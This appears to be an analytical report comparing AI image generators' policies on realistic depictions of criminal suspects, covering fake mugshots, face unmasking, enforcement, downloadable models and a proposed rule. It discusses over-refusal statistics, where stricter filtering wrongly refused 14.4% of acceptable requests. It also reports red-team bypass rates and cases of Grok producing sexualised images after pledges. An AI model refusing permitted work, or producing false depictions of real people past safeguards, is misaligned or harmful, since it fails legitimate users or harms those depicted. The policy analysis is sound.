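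In July 2026, Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture by tagging the account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that account holders were included unless they opted out, and were not notified when somebody used their likeness. Meta said it had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory imagery of real people. Public Citizen objected in *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy* that pictures already made would remain after a person opted out. Meta removed the feature a few days after the launch, according to Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*.

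The feature would have been especially bad for people under arrest. Those with public profiles would have unknowingly supplied material for fake jail scenes, and they could not easily have changed their account settings from a cell.

As of November 2026, Meta's system is based on permission. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* explains that people register their face and choose who may use it, from only themselves to everyone. Meta notifies them when someone posts a video that includes them, and they can delete it. These controls cover people who have registered, and the page describes no equivalent for someone whose photograph a stranger takes from a newspaper.

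Adobe's guidelines, updated on 15 May, forbid misleading or deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm, as well as violations of privacy and publicity rights (Adobe, 2026). Users may not remove the credentials Adobe attaches to AI-made files. Some of Adobe's other rules depend on whether the person is famous. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars contributors to its stock library from referring to "real known people" in a prompt, title or keyword. A community manager posting on Adobe's forum as droopydog500 (2025) explained that Adobe's generator, Firefly, will not make videos from images of famous people, to keep business customers out of legal trouble.

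Black Forest Labs makes Flux, a family of models, some of which people can download and run themselves. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), revised on 4 August, bans realistic depictions of a real person in a degrading, defamatory or misleading way without "verified, documented, and informed consent". It also bans false representations of events or people that are likely to deceive a reasonable viewer, unless they are properly disclosed. The policy bans use for any law enforcement purpose, so a police force would break it by using Flux to repair damaged photographs, as Ugail and colleagues did in a study funded by Dubai Police.

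### The policies applied to the five kinds of image

The table shows how each policy's wording applies to the five kinds of image. Enhanced and unmasked photographs share a column because no policy treats them differently. The software may block more or fewer images than the wording suggests.

| Company and date | Enhanced or unmasked photograph | Altered arrest photograph | Fabricated scene | Rendering of a description |
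|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Needs consent if it could pass as real; police need approval | Needs consent if it could pass as real | Needs consent if it could pass as real | Police need approval |
| Google, December 2024 | Forbidden if meant to deceive | Forbidden if meant to deceive | Forbidden if meant to deceive | Forbidden if meant to deceive |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Unclear | Forbidden if it shows the person in a false light | Forbidden if defamatory or in a false light | Unclear |
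| Midjourney, undated | Forbidden if it could lead to harm | Forbidden if it could lead to harm | Forbidden if it could lead to harm | Forbidden if it misleads people about its source |
| Meta, November 2026 | No specific rule | Forbidden if defamatory | Forbidden if defamatory; tagging needs permission | No specific rule |
| Adobe, May 2026 | Forbidden if misleading and potentially harmful | Forbidden if misleading and potentially harmful | Forbidden if misleading and potentially harmful | Forbidden if misleading and potentially harmful |
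| Black Forest Labs, August 2026 | Police use forbidden; others need disclosure if it could deceive | Needs documented consent if misleading or degrading | Needs documented consent if misleading or degrading | Police use forbidden; others need disclosure if it could deceive |

Image-generation companies' rules are clearest about false depictions and vaguest about pictures likely to show the wrong face, partly because the people who make those pictures often believe they are accurate.

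The policies also differ in what somebody has to know before applying them.

| Company | Does someone need to know who the person is? | Does consent matter? | Does fame matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, to get consent | Yes | Only for the opt-out |
| Google | For impersonation, yes | Where the law requires it | No |
| SpaceXSI | Usually, to judge defamation or false light | Not mentioned | No |
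| Midjourney | No | Not mentioned | Hardly |
| Meta | Yes, through an account | Yes | No |
| Adobe | For privacy and publicity rights | Only through those rights | For stock images and some video |
| Black Forest Labs | Yes, to get consent | Yes, with documents | No |

### Why a suspect fits these rules badly

Police often publish a suspect's picture because they don't know who he is. Nobody could have asked the killer in Tongyeong for consent or checked whether he had opted out. It is also unclear whose consent would count once an invented face is in circulation. The masked officer might have refused to let strangers reconstruct his face, but Steven Grove was the one who needed protection, and nobody could have known that until the accusations began.

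When police know a suspect's name, he will rarely agree to a picture of himself in handcuffs, so a strict consent rule would work well against fake mugshots. But it would also block pictures police need, because public appeals for a wanted person don't depend on that person's permission.

Fame is the worst guide of the three. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that committing a crime does not automatically make someone a public figure in defamation law. A suspect may be the most discussed person in the country for a week without having sought any public role, and has no agent or union to negotiate for him as Cranston did. A filter for famous faces needs a list of them, and a new suspect may not be added in time. Grok had redrawn the Kirk suspect's face within hours of the FBI's appeal. Such a list would also leave out strangers who resemble an invented face.

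Midjourney's wording avoids these problems best because it applies to anyone and depends only on whether the picture could do harm. But this test is vague, since almost any realistic picture of a suspect could be used to harass somebody. The rule therefore either forbids nearly all such pictures or leaves the decision to a moderator.

### Enforcement at the prompt, at the output and after publication

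Companies can enforce their rules on images of real people at three points. They can refuse a request before generating the image, check the finished image before the user sees it, or act after someone complains.

OpenAI publishes the most figures on checks of prompts and generated images. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which prompts designed to break the rules produced 3,112 images. An automated grader judged that 685 of them violated policy. The prompt check would have caught 529 of these and the image check 598. Together they would have caught 658, including 60 that the image check alone would have missed, leaving 27 that a user would have seen.

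OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire, attempts to get round the safeguards and other matters in its test results. For the more capable of the two models, 1.64% of the hostile prompts in that category produced a violating image that got past every check. The rate for real people alone could be higher or lower.

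A small failure rate per prompt understates what a persistent user can get. If every attempt had an independent 1.64% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may fail every time and others nearly always work, so the 56% figure is only illustrative.

These tests also measure the software against OpenAI's own rules. If those rules don't prohibit a sharpened face of an unknown man, the grader will count the image as safe, even if the face is inaccurate.

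Independent tests are less systematic. All three commercial tools that Cooper and Farid tried filled in the hidden parts of covered faces. TechSpot reported that soon after X's January announcement, The Verge found that people in Britain could still use Grok to undress real women in pictures. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still present and that Canada's privacy commissioner had found that xAI broke privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy*, a review of an earlier ChatGPT generator, found that the generator's filter usually blocked sexual and violent pictures but that people could still make embarrassing images of others without consent, against OpenAI's terms.

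If companies struggle to enforce a rule about bikinis, which are visible in the picture, they will find it harder to enforce one about false accusations, because a picture of a man in a jumpsuit looks the same whether he is in prison, in a film or at home.

After an image is published, companies enforce their rules mostly by acting against users' accounts. Google's enforcement help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, explains that automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse and that repeated violations may lead to account restrictions. Midjourney can suspend or ban users, but account penalties at either company don't remove images already posted to Facebook.

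The platforms where pictures spread have their own rules. X merged its separate policy on synthetic and manipulated media into a broader one on authenticity, without changing the language, according to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*. Meta applies the same standards to AI-generated posts as to any others, and may remove posts that break them and restrict the account. Those rules did not help Steven Grove, whose account Meta removed while strangers were accusing him. Platforms also cannot tell what the original photograph looked like unless somebody supplies it.

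### Why the rules do not bind a downloaded model

ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI's filters can check both the request and the resulting image. A downloadable model runs on the user's own computer, so the developer sees neither. Its filters are usually separate programs that the user can leave out. Users can also train the model further, which changes what it will produce.

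Black Forest Labs extends its usage policy to modified versions of its models, so a user who makes a fake mugshot with one still breaks the terms. To enforce this, the company would have to learn of the picture, work out that Flux made it and find the person responsible. Its *Developer Terms of Service* require customers to guarantee that they have sufficient rights in whatever they submit. Its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require businesses that run the models themselves to report matters such as the number of images they make, and to delete the model when the licence ends. These duties give the company some control over businesses that want to keep their licences, but almost none over anonymous users without a licence.

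Black Forest Labs cannot withdraw copies of its model file that people have already downloaded, so a new rule on suspects would not change how those copies work.

### The case for permissive rules

The public often has good reason to discuss and mock criminal suspects. In March 2023, while Donald Trump was waiting to learn whether New York prosecutors would charge him, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative outlet Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make pictures of Trump being arrested. Higgins made clear when he posted them that they were invented. They went viral, and he said that Midjourney then barred him without explanation. A flat ban on showing suspects under arrest would prohibit both his pictures and the fake mugshots of Dezi Freeman.

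Documentaries have a similar claim. A film about a wrongful conviction might need to show the crime as prosecutors described it, with the innocent man committing it, to explain why their account was impossible. Reporters and researchers also need to make and publish synthetic pictures when they test what the software will do.

Missing-person work is the most sympathetic case for depicting real people without their consent. Forensic artists make pictures of how a child who disappeared years ago, and who cannot consent, might look now. OpenAI's March 2025 rules barred edits to uploaded photorealistic images of children at launch, so a parent would not have been allowed to make such a picture from a photograph in ChatGPT. These pictures can also show the wrong face, but someone who resembles one risks being contacted by mistake rather than arrested.

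Stricter safeguards can also block more acceptable requests. In tests that OpenAI published in March 2025, people hired to attack the system tried to get forbidden pictures from it. With the filters alone, the system avoided violations in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the system avoided violations in 97.1% of cases but wrongly refused 14.4% of acceptable requests. The same change made almost no difference on prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, so the added refusals mainly affect people whose requests look suspicious, which would include anyone working on crime.

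Willison (2025), an independent software developer commenting on Jang's post in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, adds that when OpenAI was far ahead of its rivals, its caution seemed to impose San Francisco's values on the rest of the world.

Jang's argument is strong for memes but weaker for pictures of suspects. She weighs small everyday pleasures against hypothetical harms, but by 2026 those harms had happened, and the threats go to someone other than the person who enjoys making the picture. Her preference for precise rules aimed at real-world harm also supports a precise rule for pictures of suspects.

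### What a rule on suspects would have to say

Companies write specific rules when a particular abuse becomes notorious. xAI's 2025 policy already protected people's privacy and publicity rights, but the company later explicitly banned undressing people in images. A comparable rule on suspects would need one part for images that show the wrong face and another for images that depict the suspect falsely, because the two problems arise in different ways.

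1. Do not use the service to generate parts of a face that a photograph does not show, because they are covered, too small or too blurred, in order to identify, find or accuse someone.
2. Do not make a realistic image of a real person being arrested, held in custody, confessing or committing a crime, and do not alter a genuine picture of such an event, if viewers could take the result for a record of what happened.

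Neither part depends on whether the person consented, is famous or has been charged with a crime. The first part also applies when nobody knows who the person is. It covers any use meant to identify someone, so it includes users whom bans on deception miss because they sincerely believe the result.

The rule should make exceptions for news organisations that reproduce a fake to expose it, and for cartoons and other obvious satire. Police could apply for approval, as OpenAI now requires, on condition that they keep the original, the instructions and every version, and never publish a generated face as a photograph. When the software refuses a request, it should offer an alternative, such as brightening the frame or enlarging it without inventing detail.

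### Where the rule would misfire

The first part depends on the purpose of the request, which software cannot detect. A blurred face in a car park might belong to a burglar or to somebody's late father. Suppose, hypothetically, that people make a million requests a day to sharpen or complete a face, and 100 of them concern suspects. A filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would block 90 requests about suspects and 9,999 others, so fewer than one in a hundred refusals would be correct.

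A company could avoid sorting the requests by treating every badly blurred or covered face the same way. The software could complete the face and print a notice across the invented part, where it couldn't be cropped out without ruining the picture. Families restoring old photographs would dislike the notice, and a determined user could remove it with another program. The notice would still have made it harder to pass off the Grove pictures as showing the real face behind the mask.

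The second part is easier to apply when a user names the person or uploads a clear photograph and asks for an image of them in handcuffs. It would still block some dramatic reconstructions, and it might stop a victim from illustrating an attack that a court has found to be real. Higgins's pictures would also fail the test of whether viewers could take them for a record of real events, because they looked real once other people reposted them without his explanation. A visible label inside the image might be a fair condition for allowing work like his, although people crop labels out.

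Overly broad filters could also block people with a stake in the subject from making images of it. If the software refused any prompt containing the word "arrest", a defense lawyer could not use it to show a jury how easily someone can fake a mugshot.

Some users would move to a downloaded model. Publishers can partly address this by applying the two prohibitions to everything they release, regardless of which program made it. The sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, came close to this when he banned using AI on suspects' photographs, a rule that does not depend on any company's terms.
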